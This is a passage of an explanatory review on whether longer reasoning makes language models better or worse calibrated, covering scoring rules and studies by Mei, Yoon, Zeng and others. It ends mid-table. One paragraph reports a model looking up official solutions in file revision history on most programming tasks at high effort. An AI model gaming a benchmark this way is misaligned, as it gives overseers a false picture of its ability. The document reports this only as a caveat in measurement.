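# When extended reasoning makes language models worse at judgment under uncertainty

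## What longer reasoning is, and how judgment under uncertainty is scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Since 2024 the leading developers have trained such models to reason at length in writing before they answer. This has improved their results in mathematics, programming and other fields where a chain of correct steps ends in a correct answer. But people also ask these models whether the central bank will cut rates in March, how confident climate scientists are in a particular finding, or what grade a student will get. The model has to answer such questions with a probability or an estimate, and no reasoning it writes out can prove that number right. The question is whether more reasoning still helps in these cases.

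Experiments disagree about whether longer reasoning worsens judgment under uncertainty, partly because they use different comparisons and measures. Some compare two settings of a single model, while others compare two models. Some count right answers, while others measure how confident the model was in its wrong ones. A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another in the same test, so we need to define the terms before comparing results.

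### Tokens, chains of thought and the controls on their length

Language models read and write in tokens, units that are usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model picks each token based on all the text before it, including its own earlier output. Writing out intermediate results can therefore help, because later steps can use them. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Users of earlier models prompted for one by adding an instruction such as "think step by step". A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought without such an instruction. This training is usually reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

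According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models can generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. Customers pay for these tokens and can see how many were used, but cannot read them. Google offers summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning. So outside researchers who test a commercial model often know how long it reasoned but not what the reasoning was.

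Two kinds of settings control how much a model reasons. A thinking budget limits the number of tokens in the chain of thought. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it ranges from 0 to 24,576. Google describes the limit as soft in *Thinking*, a guide for cloud customers, and actual token counts vary around it. An effort setting is coarser, with levels such as low, medium and high, and has largely replaced the budget on newer models. Anthropic describes its effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" in *Effort*, the documentation page for the Claude models.

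The amount of reasoning that "high effort" produces varies between models. Anthropic warns customers that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as that level on Claude Sonnet 5, so results at "high" do not carry over even between neighboring versions of one product. Some of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reject requests for no reasoning. An experimenter who wants to compare reasoning with no reasoning has to use other models, often older or smaller ones.

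### Derivations and judgments

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, contrasts two questions. The first asks for 47 × 83. A model that answers at once may get it wrong. If it works through the multiplication it gets 3,901, and further reasoning doesn't change the answer, because the model can check each step against rules. The second asks for the most defensible way to decide which of two patients with identical clinical profiles, a 35-year-old single parent and a 65-year-old senior physician, should get a hospital's only ventilator. A few steps of reasoning bring out the competing principles. According to Bogdan, a model that takes fifteen steps sometimes drifts from one framing to another and ends in a less coherent position than it would after three.

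The ventilator case depends on values, but most of the relevant tests use cases where the experimenter has an answer to score against, such as a prediction market that has since settled, a student whose grade is on record, or a scientific panel that published its own confidence rating. Here, "judgment under uncertainty" means answering a question without being able to derive the answer. This includes some exam questions as well as forecasts. A chemistry question has a definite answer, but a model that lacks the relevant fact cannot reason its way to it, so its confidence in its guess is a judgment.

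A single judgment under uncertainty is nearly impossible to evaluate. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the estimate may still have been right. A pattern appears only over many questions, and each standard score summarizes a different part of it.

### The scores, on ten questions

The scores are based on stated confidence, which is the probability a model writes down that its answer is right or that an event will happen. Researchers ask the model for this number. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used prompts as simple as a request for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. Makers of closed reasoning models generally do not release the internal probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens, so stated confidence is usually the only probability researchers can get from those models.

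Suppose a model answers ten questions twice. With short reasoning it states 70% confidence every time and gets six right. With long reasoning it states 95% every time and gets seven right. (These are made-up numbers, and one extra right answer in ten would prove nothing in a real test.)

Write $p_i$ for the confidence stated on question $i$, as a number between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $N$ questions, accuracy $A$, average confidence $C$ and the overconfidence gap $G$ are

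$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i, \qquad G = C - A.$$

Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but confidence rises by 25 points, so the overconfidence gap grows from 10 points to 25.

Did the longer reasoning help, then? The Brier score puts confidence and correctness into one number, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

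Lower scores are better. At 70% confidence, a right answer scores $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and a wrong one scores $0.7^2 = 0.49$. Six right answers and four wrong ones add up to 2.5, which averages to a Brier score of 0.25. At 95% confidence, a right answer scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025. Seven right answers and three wrong ones add up to 2.725, for a Brier score of 0.2725. By this measure, the long reasoning made the result worse, even though more of the answers were right. The result is also worse than the 0.25 a model would get by assigning 50% to every answer, however many were right.

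A little algebra shows where the damage comes from. When every answer carries the same confidence $p$, the Brier score splits into two parts:

$$B = (p - A)^2 + A(1 - A).$$

For short reasoning that is 0.01 + 0.24, and for long reasoning 0.0625 + 0.21. The part that depends only on accuracy improved, from 0.24 to 0.21. If the model had reasoned at length and still stated 70%, it would have scored 0.21, better than the 0.25 it scored with short reasoning. At 90% confidence it would have matched that 0.25, so its score got worse only because its confidence rose above 90%.

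The same algebra shows why researchers like this score. If an event's true probability $q$ replaces $A$, the expected score for stating $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. A score whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one is called a proper scoring rule. A count of right answers does not have this property, because it ignores the stated probability. That is one reason to look closely at verifiable-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct.

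For yes-or-no forecasts, the overconfidence gap has to use the confidence in whichever side the forecaster favored. Subtracting the share of events that happened from the average probability given to "yes" measures a lean toward "yes" instead. A forecaster who says 95% half the time and 5% the other half averages 50%, so if half the events happen, that difference is zero, even if the forecasts are no better than coin tosses. The Brier score is the same whether it is calculated from the probability of "yes" or from the confidence in the favored side.

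### Calibration error, and a floor under it

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right at that confidence. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70%, on 90% of those to which it gives 90%, and so on. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence (say 0–10%, 10–20% and upward), takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its size:

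$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(b) - \mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. In the ten-question example, all the answers in each set fall in one bin, so the ECE equals the overconfidence gap, which is 0.10 for short reasoning and 0.25 for long.

With more bins the two can part, but only in one direction. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

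$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(b) - \mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr)\Bigr| = |C - A| = |G|.$$

If a model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in another, the two errors partly cancel in the overall gap, while the ECE counts both in full. The two measures are equal when all miscalibrated bins err in the same direction. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) proves the general version, without bins, using Jensen's inequality.

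Readers can use this to check published numbers quickly. If a paper reports an average confidence of 90%, an accuracy of 65% and an ECE of 0.15, at least one of the three is wrong or they describe different sets of answers, because the ECE cannot be below 0.25. The check needs a small allowance for rounding, and a larger one if the researchers used each bin's midpoint instead of its average confidence, which can lower the minimum ECE by up to 0.05 with ten equal-width bins.

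There is no matching ceiling, and a high ECE does not by itself show overconfidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) warns that ECE ignores direction, so it can mix overconfidence with underconfidence. A claim that reasoning makes a model overconfident also needs the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Neither set of ten answers gives a user any help in deciding which ones to double-check, since the confidence is the same throughout. The missing quality is discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), for which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, give a helpful reading. Someone draws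 one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A third case in the example shows how this differs from calibration. Long reasoning again yields seven right answers, but the model states 95% confidence on those seven and 60% on the three it gets wrong.

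| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Long reasoning, with doubts stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of ten | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Stated confidence | 70% on all | 95% on all | 95% on right answers, 60% on wrong ones |
| Overconfidence gap | 10 points | 25 points | 14.5 points |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.110 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third case still has twice the ECE of short reasoning, but it is by far the most useful of the three, because a user who rechecks everything below 90% will catch every mistake, and the Brier score reflects that. Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Recalibration adjusts stated probabilities afterwards with a formula fitted to past results, for instance turning every 95% into 70%. Sarfati and colleagues point out that rescaling doesn't change the AUROC if it keeps the confidences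 in the same order. A formula can largely undo the harm if reasoning raises every confidence by a similar amount, but if reasoning pushes right and wrong answers alike to 95%, no formula that uses only the stated number can separate them.

### What the designs can show about cause

The claim that longer reasoning *makes* judgment worse is causal, and methods of studying reasoning length differ greatly in how well they support causal claims.

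Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is the weakest of these methods. Althoubi (2026) observes in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that the two usually differ in training data, later training, size and even how they split text into tokens. If the reasoning model is more overconfident, any of these differences could be the cause. The comparison can help a buyer choose between two products, but it cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

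Another approach has one model answer each question many times and sorts the answers by length. Wrong answers tend to be longer. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small reasoning models answered 150 mathematics problems ten times each. On problems where a model got some attempts right and others wrong, its wrong attempts were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. In *U-Space* (2026), the median reasoning length on four benchmarks was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, though the two distributions overlapped heavily. These figures alone do not show that longer reasoning caused the errors.

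Longer answers may well be wrong more often because models write more when they are struggling. Hard questions produce both long answers and wrong ones, which is enough to create this correlation when a researcher pools different questions. Comparing answers to the same question removes that explanation, but a particular attempt may still run long because it went wrong early and the model got stuck. *Re²* (2026) provides direct evidence for this. Researchers drew 128 answers per problem and found that longer ones were less accurate even within a problem. They then cut wrong answers off at various points and had the model continue from there. For most of them, the first 20% of the text already lowered the chance of success significantly, so the bad start came before most of the length. Failed attempts in *LongReasonArena* (2025) often went back and forth between wrong results, returning to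 ones the model had already rejected.

The pattern also depends on how hard the question is. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy hardly changed with length on easy questions, which the model got right anyway, or on the hardest, which it got wrong anyway. Length mattered much only on questions the model could sometimes solve, where accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers. The average effect of length across a benchmark therefore depends on how many of these questions the benchmark contains.

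In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of the plan it follows. From many answers by the same model to the same question, they picked pairs that followed the same plan, with one at least one and a half times as long as the other. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, but with the plan held fixed, the effect of length fell to about zero. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answer in a pair was less accurate by only half a percentage point on a standard set of mathematics problems. A raw correlation between length and error is therefore weak evidence that longer reasoning does harm. But these results don't show that it is harmless, because pairing answers that share a plan excludes cases in which further reasoning leads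 a model to drop a sound plan for a worse one. The questions also all had checkable answers.

It is better for the experimenter to set the reasoning length. If one model answers the same questions at several budgets or effort levels, confusion during an attempt cannot explain differences in the averages, because the level was chosen beforehand. Bogdan tested seven models on 45 questions, assigning no reasoning, about three, seven or fifteen steps, or no limit, and fixed the analysis plan before collecting the data. On questions with no settled answer, longer assigned reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points. Control questions with definite answers showed no such drop. The effect was clear in the mid-sized and larger open models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. The word "accuracy" needs care here because the forecasting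 questions concern events that resolve in 2027 or later, so there are no outcomes yet to score them against.

When Bogdan analyzed the same responses by the number of steps the models actually wrote, the relation reversed. How much a model writes depends partly on how its work on the question is going, so using the realized count reintroduces the symptom problem. The same caution applies to experiments on inverse scaling, where performance falls as reasoning gets longer, if they plot accuracy against tokens used instead of the budget set.

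Even when a comparison varies only the effort setting, that setting may change more than the length of the reasoning. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied only the effort level on programming tasks whose files contained the official solutions in their revision history. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol looked up the solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. Differences between settings can also arise by chance. On another benchmark, the same model failed eight tasks at extra-high effort that it had solved at high, and solved five that it had failed, but each task ran only once per level. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs on a further benchmark, such reversals appeared at about the rate expected by chance.

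The remaining design is the forced answer, in which the model is made to skip its chain of thought. Sarfati and colleagues give the model an empty, already closed reasoning section followed by the opening of the answer field, so the next thing it writes must be its answer. The question and model stay the same, so any systematic difference comes from the presence of the reasoning. The comparison doesn't show whether the ten-thousandth token helps more than the thousandth. It may also be unfair to the short answer, since a model trained to reason first has had little practice at answering without reasoning. The reasoning must also actually be off. Althoubi reports that another researcher tried to turn off a hosted model's thinking and found that the provider accepted the instruction but ignored it. Althoubi instead used Qwen3 models, which have freely available weights and can run with thinking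 on or off.

That experiment also shows that comparing wrong answers with thinking on and off can mislead, because the two sets of errors come from different problems. Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes a model's errors more alike, drawing eight answers per problem in each mode. On one mathematics benchmark, the smaller model produced at least two wrong answers on 117 problems with thinking off, but on only 25 with thinking on. The 25 are presumably harder, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had failed at least twice. Errors were still more alike with thinking on in all nine comparisons that had enough data. A report that a model is more confident in its wrong answers after long reasoning needs the same check, because the reasoning may have corrected the low-confidence mistakes and left the ones the model was already confident about.

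## Stated confidence on exam and trivia questions: two studies with opposite headlines

In June 2025 Mei and colleagues, at Princeton University, reported that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) appeared to find the opposite in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. Both teams asked exam and trivia questions and scored the models' stated confidence. Both headlines could be true, because Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less in the same model, while Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. Each study's results are more mixed than its headline.

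### More depth in the same model

Mei and colleagues tested four models released between December 2024 and February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) on five sets of questions. ARC-Challenge and MMLU are older exam collections, and all four models scored above 90% on them. Accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated intermediate steps. SimpleQA asks for short facts, such as who won a particular award in 2010, and its makers kept only questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once. No model reached 40% on it.

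Stated confidence mostly stayed above 85%, even on the hard sets. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on every question, its ECE falls as its accuracy rises, and the results were close to this pattern. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four models, though each correlation is calculated from only five averages, one per question set.

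The study includes no ordinary models. Its only outside comparison is with an early version of GPT-4. Mei and colleagues report that this model's ECE on part of MMLU is 0.7 and say this is lower than that of every reasoning model. The 0.7 must be a misprint, because an overconfident model that answers more than 90% of questions correctly cannot have an ECE above 0.1.

Mei and colleagues could vary the depth of reasoning only in Claude and o3-mini. They ran o3-mini at low, medium and high effort, estimated how many tokens each level used, and gave Claude matching thinking budgets. They then averaged the two models' results. The published version states that, on average, deeper reasoning brought higher accuracy and *better* calibration, but the abstract leaves this out.

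The average combines very different results across question sets. On GPQA, going from low to high depth raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose considerably more.

The GPQA result is less reassuring than it looks, because deeper reasoning probably raised confidence there too, though it raised accuracy by more. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, a 10.8-point gain in accuracy with unchanged confidence would have cut ECE by 10.8 points. ECE fell by only 5.5 points, so average confidence must have risen by about 5.3. This estimate treats the published percentages as percentage points and ignores a small change in which answers counted, since the models failed to follow the answer format more often at greater reasoning depth, especially on GPQA.

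Across all five sets, the share of answers given 85–100% confidence grew with depth, and accuracy within parts of that range fell. This could happen even if no answers changed. If an answer that would have received 80% at low depth receives 92% at high depth, it joins the 90–95% group and can lower that group's accuracy.

### Questions the models never got right

The strongest-sounding evidence for the headline comes from questions a model got wrong at all three reasoning depths. From low to high depth, ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Mei and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought.

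Because this comparison uses the same questions at every depth, mistakes that deeper reasoning corrects cannot distort it. But accuracy on these questions is zero by selection, and ECE then reduces to average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(b) - 0\bigr| = C.$$

So o3-mini's average confidence in its persistent mistakes rose by 7 points, but this doesn't show that its calibration got worse overall. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at low depth with 60% confidence in each and gets 40 right. At high depth, it states 67% confidence in each and gets 60 right, including the original 40. Its overconfidence gap has shrunk from 20 points to 7, but ECE on the 40 questions it got wrong both times has risen from 0.60 to 0.67. Any general rise in confidence will show up as worse calibration on questions chosen this way, even if accuracy rises more.

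Mei and colleagues don't report how much confidence rose on questions the models always got *right*. If it rose by about 7 points there too, recalibration could undo most of the damage. If it rose by less, discrimination probably suffered. They report ECE and the largest error in any one bin, but neither measures discrimination. They also point to a similar result in people, who tend to become more confident when given more time to think, even if their answers stay the same.

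### A second look at the reasoning

Mei and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. After a model had answered, they put the question, the reasoning and the answer into a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be correct, without allowing it to be changed. In one example, a model answered with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a work from the sculptor Richard Serra in 1961. The correct year was 1969. The output from the second session described the reasoning as reliant on biographical guesswork and gave the answer a 20% chance of being correct.

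They tried three versions of the instruction. A neutral version asked the model to think about the reasoning and rate the answer. A critical version told it to identify the flaws. The third was also critical but hid the original confidence, so that the model could not anchor on it. Averaged over the models, the neutral version raised ECE slightly and the critical ones lowered it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini improved, most of all on SimpleQA. Claude got worse, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. (Gemini took no part because it gave too little access to its reasoning.)

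All three models got one chemistry question wrong, but they responded differently when asked to check their answers. Claude was initially 90% confident. When told to look for flaws, it found no significant ones, and all three versions of the check raised its confidence to 95%. o3-mini began at 95%, stayed there after the neutral check, and dropped to 75% and 80% after the critical ones. However, it criticized its reasoning only for lacking detail and never found the mistake.

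An instruction to find flaws may therefore lower confidence in good and bad answers alike. In an overconfident model, that reduces ECE whether or not the flaws are real. On StrategyQA, where the models were usually right, the critical check that hid the original confidence raised ECE slightly, as expected if it lowered confidence regardless of whether answers were correct. The wording also seems to matter a lot. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek R1 to assess its confidence in a second turn of the same conversation, and its ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551.

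### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Yoon and colleagues paired each of six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with an ordinary model built on the same base. For example, they paired Qwen2.5-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning text written by its larger R1 model. For Qwen3, they compared the same model with thinking on and off.

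Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual recall, where reasoning usually adds little accuracy. The other four were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two difficult exam collections, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Every model had instructions to reason step by step, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The ordinary models also wrote out their reasoning, but it was shorter and went straight to an answer. The reasoning models explored alternatives, checked their work and backtracked, which Yoon and colleagues call slow thinking.

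By their count, the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 settings. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen was about as accurate as its non-reasoning counterpart (72.7% against 71.8%) but had a much lower ECE (0.042 against 0.129). The non-reasoning model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges. Better calibration didn't depend on better answers, since on NonambigQA the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

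The count of 33 should be 32. The three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues discuss all concern AUROC, but R1-Distill-Qwen also had a worse ECE than its counterpart on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, 0.105 against 0.094. In addition, the results for QwQ, another of the reasoning models, and for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical to three decimals on all six sets. Two different models would not produce 24 identical figures, so one row is presumably a copying error. This matters because Qwen3 is the only pair in which both sides have the same weights. But Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen3 again with the verbal labels alone, and thinking cut its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA.

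Yoon and colleagues also tried asking for confidence as a plain number, as Mei and colleagues had done. Calibration generally got worse, and on NonambigQA most of the reasoning models' advantage in ECE disappeared. Of the four reasoning models tested, one still had a better ECE than its counterpart, one was level, one was slightly worse, and GLM-Z1 was much worse, at 0.306 against 0.217. AUROC was still higher for the reasoning model in all four pairs on both trivia sets. The gain in discrimination therefore looks more robust than the gain in calibration, which depends partly on how the model is asked for its confidence.

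### What in the reasoning helps

To see when the improvement arises, Yoon and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at every tenth of its length and made the model answer from that point. On the two trivia sets, the reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily as the chain went on, while their accuracy changed little. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had done any reasoning.

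They also edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and had the model answer again from the edited text. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it removed every alternative and change of direction, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

| Chain of thought | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
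|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing explicit reflection on confidence had little effect. Removing the hedges made the model overconfident but improved its AUROC, because on TriviaQA it then used almost only two confidence levels, 95% for answers that were generally right and 65% for answers that were generally wrong. Removing the alternatives hurt calibration most. With only the supporting steps left, ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning.

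A model's overconfidence after reading a one-sided case for its answer isn't surprising, and the editing also shortened the text. Still, the result suggests how Mei and colleagues' headline could be true. Long reasoning should help calibration if it keeps considering other answers and hurt it if it only elaborates on a single answer.

A further test makes differences in training a less likely explanation for the gains. Without changing the weights, Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary models three examples of slow thinking and asked them to reason the same way. ECE fell for all three on both trivia sets. It fell most for GLM-4, from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. Accuracy was flat or lower in four of the six cases.

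But calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models think longer by adding "Wait," whenever the models were about to stop. This is their closest equivalent to Mei and colleagues' depth experiment. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the quality of slow thinking matters more than the quantity.

### Does it depend on whether reasoning can find the answer?

The two studies could both be right if the first stretch of reasoning improves confidence and further reasoning helps only when it also raises accuracy. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) provide the best test of the claim about further reasoning in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They varied how long each of 14 models reasoned about three sets of factual questions, without access to search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise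 to say "I don't know", so whether a model answered is a crude measure of its confidence.

More reasoning did little for accuracy in most models, but it changed how often they tried to answer, usually making them try more. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b as reasoning grew more than eightfold. In gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at lower effort. Wrong answers fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a small distilled model, mainly because these two declined more often. Zhao and colleagues add that turning thinking on can still help, but that the gains from additional thinking level off.

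Zeng and colleagues tested the idea on different types of question. They compared ordinary models with models trained on reasoning text, and with models trained on reasoning text and then with reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues also studied the three 32-billion-parameter models from this comparison.

| | Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (trained on reasoning text) | Skywork-OR1-32B (reinforcement learning added) |
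|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 39.4% | 62.6% | 63.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond ECE | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| GPQA-Diamond AUROC | 0.603 | 0.798 | 0.790 |
| SimpleQA accuracy | 5.3% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| SimpleQA ECE | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| SimpleQA AUROC | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.615 |

On the science questions, every measure improved, including discrimination, which doesn't necessarily improve when accuracy does. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose by two points at most, and neither ECE nor AUROC improved. The reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. On SimpleQA and another factual set, FreshQA, they left only 76 and 63 questions unanswered, compared with 2,492 for the ordinary model. When R1-Distill-Qwen answered questions that the ordinary model had declined, it was right 3.7% of the time, and its ECE was 0.717, which implies an average confidence of about 75%.

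The ECE figures for SimpleQA cover only the questions each model attempted, so the ordinary model benefited from skipping many it didn't know. Zeng and colleagues also compared the models on factual questions that all three had attempted. Accuracy was about 17% for each, and ECE was 0.591 for the ordinary model, 0.640 for the distilled one and 0.600 for the one trained with reinforcement learning. The extra questions the other two models attempted therefore explain part of the gap in ECE, but the distilled model was still worse calibrated than the ordinary one.

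R1-Distill-Qwen was much better calibrated than Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA in one study and worse calibrated on SimpleQA in the other, and reasoning added little accuracy in either. The most obvious difference is difficulty, since the models answer nearly three quarters of the questions correctly on TriviaQA and about one in fifteen on SimpleQA. Perhaps extended reasoning helps a model detect when its recall is unreliable, but not when it has no relevant information at all. The confidence scales also differed, since Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage or a probability instead of using the ten labels.

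Whether reasoning raises accuracy is a good guide to whether it improves calibration, then, but not a complete one. Zeng and colleagues' largest pair, DeepSeek V3 and R1, shows both effects. On factual questions that both attempted, R1 was 7 points more accurate, but its ECE was 18 points lower. If both models were overconfident throughout, R1 must have stated about 11 points less confidence. (R1 is not V3 with reasoning training simply added, so other differences may have contributed.)

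Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found an even larger calibration gap between reasoning and chat models, with almost no difference in performance. In a preregistered study, they asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to say how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. The five reasoning models scored 54.2% on average and the six chat models 52.8%; the best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%. The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models.

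These models were not matched pairs, and the chat group included some small and old ones. The task also suits reasoning unusually well. Nobody can deduce when a particular person will die, but a model that remembers roughly how mortality rises with age can work out the probability step by step. Reasoning may therefore improve stated confidence when it can derive either the answer or the uncertainty around it, which it usually can't do on SimpleQA.

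Several other studies loosely fit this account. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on questions with many valid solutions, where continued searching turns up solutions that a quick answer misses. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports only minor calibration differences between reasoning and ordinary models on short factual and science questions, a weaker result than Yoon and colleagues obtained on TriviaQA. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models estimated quantities such as health statistics and gave intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it at most 44% of the time, whatever the model and effort level. Effort had no consistent effect, and ordinary models were about as overconfident, so reasoning cannot be the main source of the overconfidence in that study.

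Results also change when researchers infer confidence from a model's behavior instead of asking for it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of the probabilities the models assigned to their own tokens. But in all 16 comparisons, it improved the calibration of agreement, meaning how often repeated attempts gave the same answer. Althoubi measured discrimination and found that agreement separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better with thinking off. On the kinds of problems the main tests covered, the larger of two Qwen3 models had an AUROC of 0.956 with thinking off and 0.939 with it on. On other kinds, the figures were 0.893 and 0.830. The differences on individual question sets were too small to be conclusive.

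*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) gives more direct evidence that even a little reasoning, not just an excess, can make a model more overconfident. In its test on climate and cancer findings, Gemini 2.5 Flash was least overconfident with a thinking budget of zero, and its overconfidence grew over the first few hundred tokens.

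## Guessing how sure scientists are about climate and cancer risks

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives many of its findings a confidence label, such as "medium confidence". The scientists who write its reports choose each label based on the quality and quantity of the evidence and how much experts agree. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Romain Lacombe, Kerrie Wu and Eddie Dilworth of Stanford University hid these labels and asked language models to recover them. They concluded that a larger reasoning budget "consistently impairs" calibration.

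The test has 300 sentences: 50 labeled low, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high. They come from a collection of 8,094 that Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) assembled for *ClimateX* from the panel's latest reports. A model that always answered "medium" would score 33.3%. Three college-educated volunteers who were not scientists scored 36.2%.

A second test uses 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has assessed. The agency sorts them into five groups by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer: carcinogenic, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic, not classifiable, and probably not carcinogenic. The model has to guess each one's group from its name.

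### One model at many thinking budgets

The claim about reasoning length depends on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran it at thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens, its maximum. As the budget increased, accuracy on the climate set rose a little, fell well below its starting point and then recovered.

| Thinking budget | Climate accuracy | Right answers out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% | 125 |
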